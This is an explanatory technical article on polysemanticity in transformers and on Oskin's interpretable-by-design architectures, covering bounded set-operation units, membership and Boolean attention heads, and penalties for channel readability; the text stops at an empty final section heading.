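# Polysemanticity and Opaque Attention Layers in Language Models Built to Be Interpretable

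## Background: transformers, features and units with several meanings

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. People choose its architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the rules it uses to make predictions. Training encodes those rules in millions or billions of unlabeled numerical weights. Interpretability research tries to work out what these weights do, and most of it studies models that have already been trained. A smaller line of work changes the design before training so that a person can interpret the model's internal units directly. These models are easier to understand than ordinary ones, but many of their units still respond to several unrelated things, and their early attention layers remain hard to explain.

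### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up a vector for each token. This vector is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then adds something to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no computation itself. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and writes to it by adding its result to the vector.

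Each layer has two parts, attention and feed-forward, so one layer amounts to two additions. With $h_{\ell-1}$ for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

These equations leave out layer normalisation, a step that rescales a vector before the next part reads it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, omit it too, since for any one input it mostly just reweights the terms of the sum. (It does matter in one episode below.)

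The feed-forward layer works on one token position at a time, and computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the stream vector to a longer one, typically four times as long. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each coordinate of the longer vector separately. The simplest choice of $\sigma$, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The matrix $W_2$ then maps the result back to the width of the stream. The coordinates of the longer vector are the layer's hidden units, or neurons.

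After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total of the results. Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum if the final rescaling is held fixed. It has one term for the original token and one for every component that wrote to the stream, so researchers can calculate how much each component contributed to a particular token's logit.

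### What one attention head computes

Feed-forward layers never combine information from different positions. That is the job of attention. An attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently of one another. Write $x_j$ for the stream vector at position $j$. To update position $i$, a head goes through these steps:

1. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the position it is updating, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ for that position and every earlier one.
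2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's width, and applies a softmax. The results are the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to 1.
3. It computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ for each of those positions. A value vector is short, often 64 or 128 numbers, and each of its coordinates is a value channel.
4. It averages the value vectors using the attention weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$.

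The head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$. The query and key matrices affect this output only through $A_{ij}$, and the value and output matrices only through the product $W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues therefore split a head into a query-key circuit, which determines the positions the head reads from, and an output-value circuit, which determines what it moves from them.

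In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that, after an earlier "keep", raised the probability of both "in mind" and "at bay". Such a head also has to raise the probability of "in bay" and "at mind", because nothing in it relates all three words at once. Its query-key circuit relates "keep" to the current word ("in" or "at"), and its separate output-value circuit relates "keep" to the next word ("mind" or "bay").

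Of the two circuits, the query-key circuit is much easier to inspect, because anyone can plot the attention weights and see which positions received them. Values are harder to read. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Mark Oskin (2026) examined an ordinary 12-layer model with 125 million parameters that continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". He translated the outputs of its components into vocabulary words by passing them through the unembedding. One feed-forward unit in layer 10 promoted words like "best", "worst" and "first", and another in layer 11 promoted "hell", "dead" and "crime", a combination that plausibly leads to "worst". The attention heads promoted incoherent tokens, with "worst" ranked beyond 44,000. The most obvious way of reading a value therefore fails, but the heads may still have carried something intelligible. A head may move information that later layers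 use but that corresponds to no word, and a translation into words would miss it.

### Features, and units that respond to several

Researchers who look inside a unit or a value channel usually hope to find a feature, which is a property of the text that the model represents internally, such as "this word is a comparative". The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would include arbitrary mixtures. The second, any property that humans understand, would exclude properties that a network might find before people do. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing the feature's activation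 should change the behaviour that goes with it.

Researchers generally think of a feature as a direction in activation space. The further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. This view is useful in many cases, but Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation and list counterexamples.

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For a neuron to count as polysemantic, Barez and colleagues also require that intervening on it affect behaviour connected with both concepts it responds to.

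Asking what a single coordinate means makes sense only if something distinguishes that coordinate from other directions. In the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ does this because it acts on each coordinate separately. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from and write to it, and get the same model with entirely different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues describe the hidden layer as having a privileged basis and the residual stream as lacking one. The value vector of an ordinary attention head also lacks one, since any rotation applied after $W_V$ can be undone in $W_O$. A single value channel in an ordinary model therefore has no meaning of its own, polysemantic or otherwise, unless the design gives it one.

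### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store many more features than it has units if their directions overlap slightly.

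A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, has an example small enough to check by hand. Take three features and two dimensions, and point the three directions 120° apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5. The stored vector is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The dot product of the stored vector with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature, and a ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

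| Strengths stored (features 1, 2, 3) | Stored vector | Raw readings | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, recovery is perfect because the overlap produces only negative readings, which the ReLU sets to zero. With two present at full strength, each subtracts half of its value from the other's reading, so both read 0.5 instead of 1, an effect called interference. If the second feature is weaker, at 0.4, its reading drops to zero. When all three are present equally, they cancel out, and no decoder can distinguish this case from one in which no features are present.

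How much interference matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of three features is present on 1 percent of tokens, independently of the others. Then exactly one is present on about 2.9 percent of tokens, and two or more on about 0.03 percent, so interference affects roughly one in a hundred of the tokens where any feature is present. If each were present on 30 percent of tokens, it would affect one in three. The number of features a network learns to store also depends on how often they occur. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

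Suppose the two coordinates in the example are neurons. The first receives 1 from feature 1 and −0.5 from each of features 2 and 3. The second receives 0.87 from feature 2 and −0.87 from feature 3. Both neurons are polysemantic, and rotating the three directions doesn't help, because there are only two axes to align them with.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, however. Shi and colleagues point out that two perpendicular features in two dimensions, turned by 45°, also give two neurons that each respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. Barez and colleagues therefore still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Some recent work is more sceptical. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons in the image model InceptionV1.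 Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. For language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. This finding concerns a neuron's output, so a neuron that adds only one concept could still activate on a mix of unrelated texts.

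The example also leaves out that interference can be useful. Features in real text often occur together, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, their overlap can help to reconstruct them. Two features may then share a unit because they tend to occur together, so calling them "unrelated" requires some care.

### Taking a model apart, or building a different one

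Faced with mixed units, researchers can decompose a finished model or constrain a new one before training it.

Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to decompose activations into features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to turn an activation vector from the trained model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the vector from the few that are not. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the numbers in the list. Each entry has its own direction in activation space and counts as a candidate feature. Researchers name the feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

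The result is an approximation that describes the original model only indirectly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) tries to describe the model more directly by decomposing its weights. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, it found attention computations spread across several heads, so even the head may be the wrong unit to divide the model into. Researchers have become somewhat less enthusiastic about complete decompositions. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which long had full understanding as its main goal, has shifted its priorities towards work likely to help AI safety now or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

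Earlier attempts to constrain a model in advance have partly succeeded. Softmax linear units, an activation function from 2022 that Barez and colleagues discuss, multiply each neuron's input by its softmax share, so that one strongly activated neuron suppresses its neighbours. This made more neurons monosemantic, but the suppressed neurons still carried many features at small magnitudes. The layer normalisation that followed scaled them back up, so the mixing of features had moved to a part of the model that the constraint did not control.

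Later designs constrain the model more. Weight-sparse models set most of their weights to exactly zero, so each neuron has few inputs. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) introduced feed-forward units that each compute "A and B" or "A and not B" on two inputs between 0 and 1. *Legible-by-Construction* puts similar bounds on the values that attention heads move. Every unit in these models has a named operation from the start. Oskin still finds polysemantic channels in them, but argues that superposition now determines only whether the inputs A and B each have a single meaning, which he calls "a strictly smaller problem".

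Polysemanticity is probably a smaller problem in models built to be interpretable, but how much smaller is not obvious, because a named operation can still combine two inputs that each represent a mixture of concepts. Restricting a model to named operations may leave only the inputs to a unit mixed, or it may also leave concepts spread over many units and jobs spread over many attention heads (attention superposition). *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports that the share of an attention head's channels that pass its readability test rises from 18 percent in shallow layers to 78 percent in deep ones, so the early layers need a separate explanation. How much remains unexplained also depends on the test. A channel can count as readable because it switches cleanly between 0 and 1, even if the texts that switch it on have nothing in common.

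## Units that combine two bounded inputs

An ordinary hidden unit has no clean way to represent the absence of a feature. If a direction in the stream stands for "this is a heading", a low reading along it could mean that the text is not a heading, but it could also come from interference with other features. A unit for "a quotation but not a heading" therefore has no obvious input for "not a heading". In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin borrows a solution from earlier work on logical queries over databases of facts, which is to restrict every input to between 0 and 1 and treat it as a degree of truth. If $B$ is the degree to which something is a heading, $1-B$ is the degree to which it isn't.

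### The feed-forward unit, step by step

The layer reads the stream vector $x$ at one position and does the following:

1. It multiplies $x$ by two separate matrices, $W_a$ and $W_b$.
2. It passes every resulting number through a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. This gives the operands $A$ and $B$.
3. For each pair of operands it computes two products, $A \cdot B$ ("A and B") and $A \cdot (1-B)$ ("A and not B"). These are the set-operation units.
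4. It multiplies the list of products by an output matrix $W_o$ and adds the result to the stream.

As an equation, with $\odot$ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_o\,[\,A \odot B\,;\ A \odot (1-B)\,], \qquad A = \sigma(W_a x), \quad B = \sigma(W_b x)$$

Suppose that for one pair the two projections come out at 2.2 and −2.2. The sigmoid turns these into $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.1$. "A and B" is then $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and "A and not B" is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Other values work the same way:

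| A | B | A and B | A and not B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Each product has its own column in $W_o$, which is the vector it adds to the stream. Call the two columns $c_{\text{and}}$ and $c_{\text{not}}$. The pair in the first row adds $0.09\,c_{\text{and}} + 0.81\,c_{\text{not}}$. A later paper, Oskin (2026), *Through the Looking Glass*, rearranges this sum into a form that is easier to think about:

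$$A\,\big[\,c_{\text{not}} + B\,(c_{\text{and}} - c_{\text{not}})\,\big]$$

$A$ sets how much the pair writes, and $B$ sets the mixture of the two columns. If $A$ is near zero, the pair writes almost nothing, whatever $B$ is. Training can put anything in the columns, so the name "A and not B" describes when a unit is active but not what effect it has.

If $B$ stays at 0.5 on every input, as in the last row of the table, both products equal half of $A$, and the pair works like a single ordinary sigmoid unit. Training can therefore stop using the second operand without losing the unit. A unit that multiplies two unbounded projections lacks this fallback, because setting either projection to zero makes its output zero. A unit with bounded inputs can also be labeled "A and B" even though its output depends only on $A$.

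A pair has two input rows and two output columns, the same number of weights as two ordinary units, so it can replace two of them without changing the size of the model. In the main model of the first paper, each layer has 2,304 ordinary units and 384 operand pairs, so set operations use a quarter of the layer's weights. The ordinary units use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that lets small negative values through. The output columns of the set-operation units start at zero, so the layer begins as a slightly narrower GELU layer and uses the new units only if they prove helpful during training.

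The products clearly help on some problems. Oskin trained small networks without attention to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With a single layer, set-operation units handled strings of up to 8 bits, GELU units up to 6, and products of unbounded inputs only up to 2. He found no comparable gain in predicting the next word of a web page, which rarely calls for this kind of computation.

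### A tie on perplexity and a loss on grammar

The language models have 12 layers and are trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In the first three papers, Oskin trained each design only once, at 125 million parameters, so small differences between designs could be due to chance.

He compares them on perplexity, LAMBADA and BLiMP. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. LAMBADA tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage when the final sentence alone isn't enough to guess it. BLiMP contains sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

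On perplexity the first design and the all-GELU baseline were nearly level, at 19.11 and 19.00 after one pass over the data (an epoch) and 18.36 and 18.32 after two. The other two measures came out as follows, with a third model that also has the sequence quantifiers described below:

| Model | LAMBADA, epoch 1 | LAMBADA, epoch 2 | BLiMP, epoch 1 | BLiMP, epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GELU | 0.254 | 0.275 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
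| A quarter set operations | 0.262 | 0.273 | 0.788 | 0.790 |
| The same, with gated quantifiers | 0.271 | 0.264 | 0.810 | 0.810 |

The LAMBADA differences probably mean little. For *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin trained the GELU baseline eight times, changing only the random initialisation and the order of the data. The five runs that converged scored from 0.248 to 0.274 after one epoch.

The grammar deficit is harder to dismiss, since it grew from 0.019 to 0.033 during training and was concentrated in particular constructions. The largest losses, of up to 0.31, were on sentences that move a word out of a phrase that doesn't permit it. The model also did worse on quantifiers and on words like "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative context, even though the layer had negation built in.

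Oskin gives two explanations. The first is that pairs have less capacity for standalone features, and grammar may need many of those. The two products of a pair always add up to $A$, so the pair supplies one standalone feature and one product, while two GELU units that use the same resources supply two standalone features. The second is that set operations only combine features at a single position, whereas these constructions depend on what came earlier in the sentence. The second explanation can't be enough by itself, because a GELU unit also works at only one position and the GELU model did better.

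Still, it led him to add the quantifiers. A quantifier unit computes a bounded value $M_t = \sigma(W_q x_t)$ at each position $t$ and carries it forward in two ways:

$$E_t = \max(M_t,\ \gamma E_{t-1}), \qquad P_t = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda P_{t-1}$$

$E_t$ stands for "this occurred recently", and $P_t$ for "this proportion of recent tokens had it". Each unit learns its own rates $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. They start at about 0.99, which means almost no forgetting, but training lowered all of them, and the median trained unit loses half of $E$ in about 1.5 tokens. One unit reaches 0.57 on "neither" and promotes "or" and "nor". At the median rate, that value would fall to about 0.36 one token later. In "neither quick nor", the signal is therefore still present at "quick", where the model has to predict "nor".

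With quantifiers and a learned gate on their output, the model made up all of its deficit to the baseline on BLiMP after one epoch and about 60 percent after two. Oskin did not check whether it improved on the same constructions where it had done worse. All his quantifier models also had set-operation units, so it isn't clear whether the quantifiers repaired a weakness of those units or would help a GELU model just as much.

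### The same idea in attention

In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin bounds the values that attention heads move. The simpler version, the membership head, is an ordinary head with one sigmoid added:

$$v_j = \sigma(W_V x_j)$$

The queries, the keys, the softmax and the output matrix $W_O$ are unchanged, and the head has as many weights as before. Each value channel now holds a number between 0 and 1 that can represent how strongly a feature is present at position $j$. If the attention weights on three positions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and one channel has the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 there, the weighted sum on that channel is $0.63 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.66$.

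This small change can matter because the sigmoid acts on each channel separately. $W_O$ can then no longer undo a rotation of the value vector, as it can in an ordinary head, so the individual channels become the natural units to interpret. This doesn't guarantee that any channel is interpretable. Training also includes small penalties that encourage values to be sparse or close to 0 or 1.

The Boolean head builds the set operations into the value. It replaces $W_V$ with two matrices, each half as wide, so the number of weights is again unchanged. A head with 64 channels has 32 $A$ operands and 32 $B$ operands, which it combines into 32 channels for "A and B" and 32 for "A and not B".

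A Boolean channel combines two operands from the same token before the head averages over positions. Suppose the head attends equally to one token with $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.1$ and another with $A = 0.1$ and $B = 0.9$. The product is 0.09 at both, so the average is also 0.09, even though each feature was strongly present at one of the two positions. The channel can therefore detect a token that is both plural and a person, but not the combination of a plural at one position and a person at another.

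### Why the output has to stay free

Before bounding the value, Oskin tried tying the head's output to the matrix of token embeddings, so that the output would translate directly into vocabulary words. This failed because the value stopped varying with the input, although tying the output seems like the more natural way to make a head readable.

His explanation is that the tie created a shortcut. Because some tokens are much more common than others, a model can reduce its loss a good deal by predicting each token in proportion to its overall frequency. A head connected directly to the vocabulary can supply this prediction by writing the same vector at every position. The gradient pushes the head towards this easy improvement, and its output ends up constant. Anyone can read off the words it promotes, but they are the same whatever the text.

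With the value bounded and $W_O$ free, the head no longer has a direct route to the vocabulary. Training can produce any output directions that help later layers, including ones that correspond to no word. Oskin sums up the principle as constraining what a head detects but not what it writes. His account of the shortcut is plausible, but he inferred it from the collapse and did not test it separately. A bounded value can also become constant, so the principle removes only one cause of dead channels.

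### What the bounded heads cost

Models in which every head is bounded did somewhat worse than the baseline on LAMBADA. Membership heads scored between 0.214 and 0.231, depending on the penalties, and Boolean heads scored between 0.237 and 0.247. Oskin describes nearly all of his attention designs as at parity, within a band from 0.22 to 0.27, but the lower part of that band looks like a real, modest loss because the converged GELU runs he trained later never fell below 0.248. On BLiMP, the fully Boolean models were close to the baseline, scoring 0.800 to 0.805 against 0.807.

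He then combined Boolean heads throughout the model with the feed-forward layer from the first paper, including its quantifiers. The two constraints did not make each other worse. After one epoch, the 12 variants scored between 0.245 and 0.266 on LAMBADA and between 0.798 and 0.816 on BLiMP, with some scores above the baseline and some below.

He trained two of the variants for a second epoch:

| After two epochs | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | BLiMP |
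|---|---|---|---|
| All GELU | 0.275 | 78.1 | 0.823 |
| Boolean heads, a quarter of the feed-forward budget in named operations | 0.264 | 98.2 | 0.809 |
| Boolean heads, half of the budget in named operations | 0.262 | 94.6 | 0.793 |

Oskin also calls this parity, because one run per design isn't enough to rank them. That's fair for any single measure, but both variants are behind on all three, and the first feed-forward design also lost ground on grammar in its second epoch. A small disadvantage that grows with training seems at least as likely as a tie.

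### Why some conventional units stayed

A model made only of set operations would be the obvious goal, and Oskin tried to train one. He varied the share of the feed-forward budget given to set-operation units, in runs meant to last 272,687 steps:

| Share of set operations | Result |
|---|---|
| 25% | finished |
| 50% | finished, with a perplexity of 21.6 |
| 75% | diverged at about step 136,000 |
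| 90% | diverged at about step 24,000 |
| 95% | diverged at about step 32,000 |
| 100% | diverged at about step 16,000 |

The failures came with little warning. The 75 percent model seemed to train normally for more than 120,000 steps, and then its perplexity jumped from 51 to 305 within 250 steps.

One possible cause is that the layer writes ever larger vectors into the stream until one of them destabilizes the model. Oskin tested this by holding the size of the layer's output constant, which only delayed the pure model's divergence to step 19,000. Adding a linear path around the set operations delayed it to step 69,000. He suspects the sigmoids instead. A sigmoid with output $A$ has slope $A(1-A)$, which is 0.25 at $A = 0.5$, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Training pushed roughly half of the operand values into the flat ends, where the gradient is tiny and changes abruptly, and a stack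 of such layers may be prone to sudden bad updates. GELU units would help by giving the gradient another path. He presents this mechanism as unverified.

In attention, models with six membership heads and six ordinary heads per layer trained normally, and so did models with twelve membership heads. But with nine membership heads and three ordinary ones, training diverged in both a 4-layer model and a 12-layer one. When Oskin stopped training the 12-layer model, between 68 and 99 percent of the bounded channels in layers 2 to 4 were stuck near 0 or 1. The ordinary heads in layers 2 and 3 were writing vectors of size 441 and 523, compared with about 3 for the membership heads.

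He concludes that the three ordinary heads had to represent everything the bounded heads couldn't. As their outputs grew, the residual stream grew, more sigmoids saturated, and the model relied even more on those three heads. On this account, six ordinary heads are enough to handle the work, and a model with none has no ordinary head outputs to grow out of control. The snapshot was taken about 14,000 steps after the trouble began, so it shows the feedback loop already under way but not what started it. A model with nine Boolean heads and three ordinary ones trained without difficulty, so having too few ordinary heads isn't enough to cause the failure.

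In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin replaced the fixed share of GELU units with a learned blend. Each unit has a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its output comes from the set operation, and GELU supplies the rest. No unit in any run went below an $\alpha$ of about 0.2, so none became a pure GELU unit. In the main model, the average $\alpha$ was 0.81, and only about 20 percent of units were above 0.9. Most units were therefore still mixtures, and describing one as "A and B" leaves out GELU's contribution.

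Oskin later overcame this limit in *Through the Looking Glass*, where he trained a model with set operations throughout its feed-forward layers and bounded values in its attention heads. All eight runs converged. Their perplexities (19.23 to 19.43) fall within the range of the converged GELU runs (19.00 to 19.65), and their LAMBADA scores (0.234 to 0.274) largely overlap with the baseline's. The main addition was a training objective that pushes the stream vector, when decoded into the vocabulary, to be perpendicular to the final prediction in the first half of the layers and aligned with it in the second half. Oskin doesn't know why this helps, and he trained no matching model without it, so the evidence that the objective removed the limit comes from comparison with his earlier papers.

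In the repeated runs, three of the eight GELU models failed to converge properly and ended at perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The earlier model with 50 percent set operations also ended at 21.6. Oskin took that result to show a small loss in quality, but it could have been a bad run. Chance is a less likely explanation for the divergences, since all four models above 50 percent failed.

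## Scoring a unit as readable

The label "A and B" is useful only if a reader can tell whether A and B are present, which isn't possible when an operand stays near 0.5. If an operand is 1 on every token, the reader can tell that it is present, but its value carries no information about the text. Oskin therefore scores each bounded channel on how often its value is close to 0 or 1 and how much that value changes from token to token.

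### Selective, constant and fuzzy channels

For *Legible-by-Construction*, he ran each model on about 25,000 tokens of text outside its training data and recorded the value of every channel at every token. A channel is crisp if its value lies within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of the tokens. Its variance is the average squared distance between its value and its mean. Together, the two measurements give three labels:

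| Label | Crisp | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | yes | at least 0.003 |
| Constant | yes or no | below 0.003 |
| Fuzzy | no | at least 0.003 |

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin counts a channel as constant only if it is also crisp, so a channel stuck at 0.5 is now labeled fuzzy instead of constant. Selective, the label he is aiming for, means the same in both papers.

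A variance of 0.003 is a low threshold. A channel that is 1 on a share $p$ of tokens and 0 on the rest has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so it passes if it is on for about 0.3 percent of tokens. But a perfect detector for a word that occurs once in a thousand tokens would still count as constant. The threshold can also be too easy to pass. A channel that is 0 on 60 percent of tokens and 0.2 on the rest has a variance of 0.0096 and counts as selective, although its value never gets near 1.

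### The sparsity and crispness penalties

A sigmoid keeps values between 0 and 1, but it doesn't make them clear or varied. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin found that outside the first layer, the set operations drifted towards soft gates as the language model trained. When he later measured feed-forward operands trained without further pressure, about half of their values were within 0.1 of either end, and at most 1 percent of the operands were selective. He therefore adds two penalties to the training loss, summed over all tokens $t$ and channels $c$:

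$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = 0.001 \sum_{t,c} |v_{t,c}|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{crisp}} = 0.003 \sum_{t,c} v_{t,c}\,(1 - v_{t,c})$$

The sparsity penalty pushes every value towards 0, so a value stays high only where that improves the model's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The crispness penalty is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes a value of 0.3 down and a value of 0.7 up.

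The sparsity penalty works only if the values it applies to are bounded. Suppose the values in an ordinary head shrink to a hundredth of their size while the weights in $W_O$ grow a hundredfold. The head's output is the same and no channel has become more selective, but the penalty has fallen by 99 percent. A sigmoid prevents this because shrinking its input moves the value towards 0.5 rather than 0. Oskin concludes that when values are bounded, only real sparsity can satisfy the penalty.

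That is slightly overstated, because a bounded head could still keep all its values small and compensate with larger weights in $W_O$. For strongly negative inputs the sigmoid is close to an exponential, so lowering the input by a fixed amount divides the value by a nearly fixed factor. For example, an input of −3 gives 0.047, and an input of −5.3 gives 0.005.

### One value or two

Oskin tried each penalty alone and both together. These are the results for models in which every head is bounded:

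| Heads | Penalties | Operand values near 0 or 1 | Operand values above 0.9 | Selective channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | sparsity | 74% | 3.3% | 44% |
| Membership | crispness | 74% | 5.3% | 46% |
| Membership | both | 81% | 0.1% | 59% |
| Boolean | sparsity | 32% | 2.2% | 60% |
| Boolean | crispness | 53% | 12.1% | 56% |
| Boolean | both | 63% | 0.9% | 54% |

For membership heads, where each channel is a single value, he recommends using both the sparsity and crispness penalties. Together they gave the most selective channels and the lowest LAMBADA perplexity, 146 against 190 with sparsity alone and 210 with crispness alone. He reasons that a lone value tends to be weakly on everywhere, and the sparsity penalty confines it to the contexts where it matters.

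The same row shows how lenient the score can be. If the model's selective channels switched cleanly between 0 and 1, each would have to be on for at least 0.3 percent of tokens, and at least 0.18 percent of all the model's values would be above 0.9. Only 0.1 percent were, so some of these channels must get their variance from intermediate values.

A conjunction is different because it is already sparse. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each on for 10 percent of tokens, independently. Their product is on for 1 percent, so its variance is 0.0099 and it counts as selective. If the sparsity penalty cuts each operand to 3 percent, the product is on for only 0.09 percent of tokens. Its variance falls to 0.0009 and it counts as constant, although both operands would still count as selective if scored separately. With both penalties, the share of selective channels in the Boolean model fell from 60 percent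 at step 50,000 to 54 percent at the end of training. Sparser operands could explain this drop, though the explanation fits "A and B" better than "A and not B", which needs only one operand to be on.

For Boolean heads, Oskin recommends the crispness penalty alone, although sparsity alone gave a higher selective count. He computed that count on the products, which can look clear even when both operands are unclear. For example, 0.3 times 0.3 is 0.09, which is within 0.1 of 0. With sparsity alone, only 32 percent of the operand values were near either end of their range. With both penalties, the operands were crisp but almost never on, and the few channels that still varied responded mainly to common function words. With crispness alone, the operands were fairly clear and still active, and he could name more of what they detected.

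The feed-forward results, for which Oskin scored the operands themselves, are less consistent. When set operations made up a quarter of the layer's budget, 25 percent of the operands were selective with the crispness penalty alone and 13 percent with both penalties. When they made up half, the order reversed, with 11 percent selective under crispness alone and 15 percent under both. The sparsity penalty on the products barely changed the operands, and the share of operand values near 0 or 1 went from 50 to 51 percent. This makes sense because a product can be close to 0 while one of its operands is still at 0.5.

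### Why a constant channel has no penalty

The crispness penalty has a serious flaw, which Oskin traces to a short identity. Let $\mu$ be a channel's mean over many tokens. Its average penalty, leaving out the weight of 0.003, is

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mathbb{E}[v] - \mathbb{E}[v^2]$$

By definition, $\mathrm{var} = \mathbb{E}[v^2] - \mu^2$, so $\mathbb{E}[v^2] = \mathrm{var} + \mu^2$. Substituting this gives

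$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu - \mu^2 - \mathrm{var} = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{var}$$

Take a channel that is 1 on 1 percent of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.01, so $\mu(1-\mu)$ is 0.0099. Its variance is also 0.0099, and the penalty is zero. Now take a channel that is 0 on every token. Its mean and variance are both 0, and its penalty is zero too. One of these channels could be a useful detector, while the other contributes nothing that depends on the text, but the penalty is the same. A few other cases show how the penalty and the score relate:

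| Channel | Mean | Variance | Average penalty | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 1% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0 | selective |
| 0 on every token | 0 | 0 | 0 | constant |
| 1 on 0.1% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0 | constant |
| 0.2 on 40% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.08 | 0.0096 | 0.064 | selective |
| 0.4 on half of tokens, 0.6 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.24 | fuzzy |

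For a given mean, more variance makes the crispness penalty smaller, because variance enters the identity with a minus sign. Oskin's description of the penalty as "a variance-minimizer in disguise" therefore gets the sign wrong. But the mean can also move. If a channel's values range from 0.1 to 0.4, the penalty pushes all of them down, and unless the language-model loss pushes some of them up more strongly, the channel ends up at 0 on every token. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so hardly any gradient is left to bring the channel back.

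### Collapse and repair

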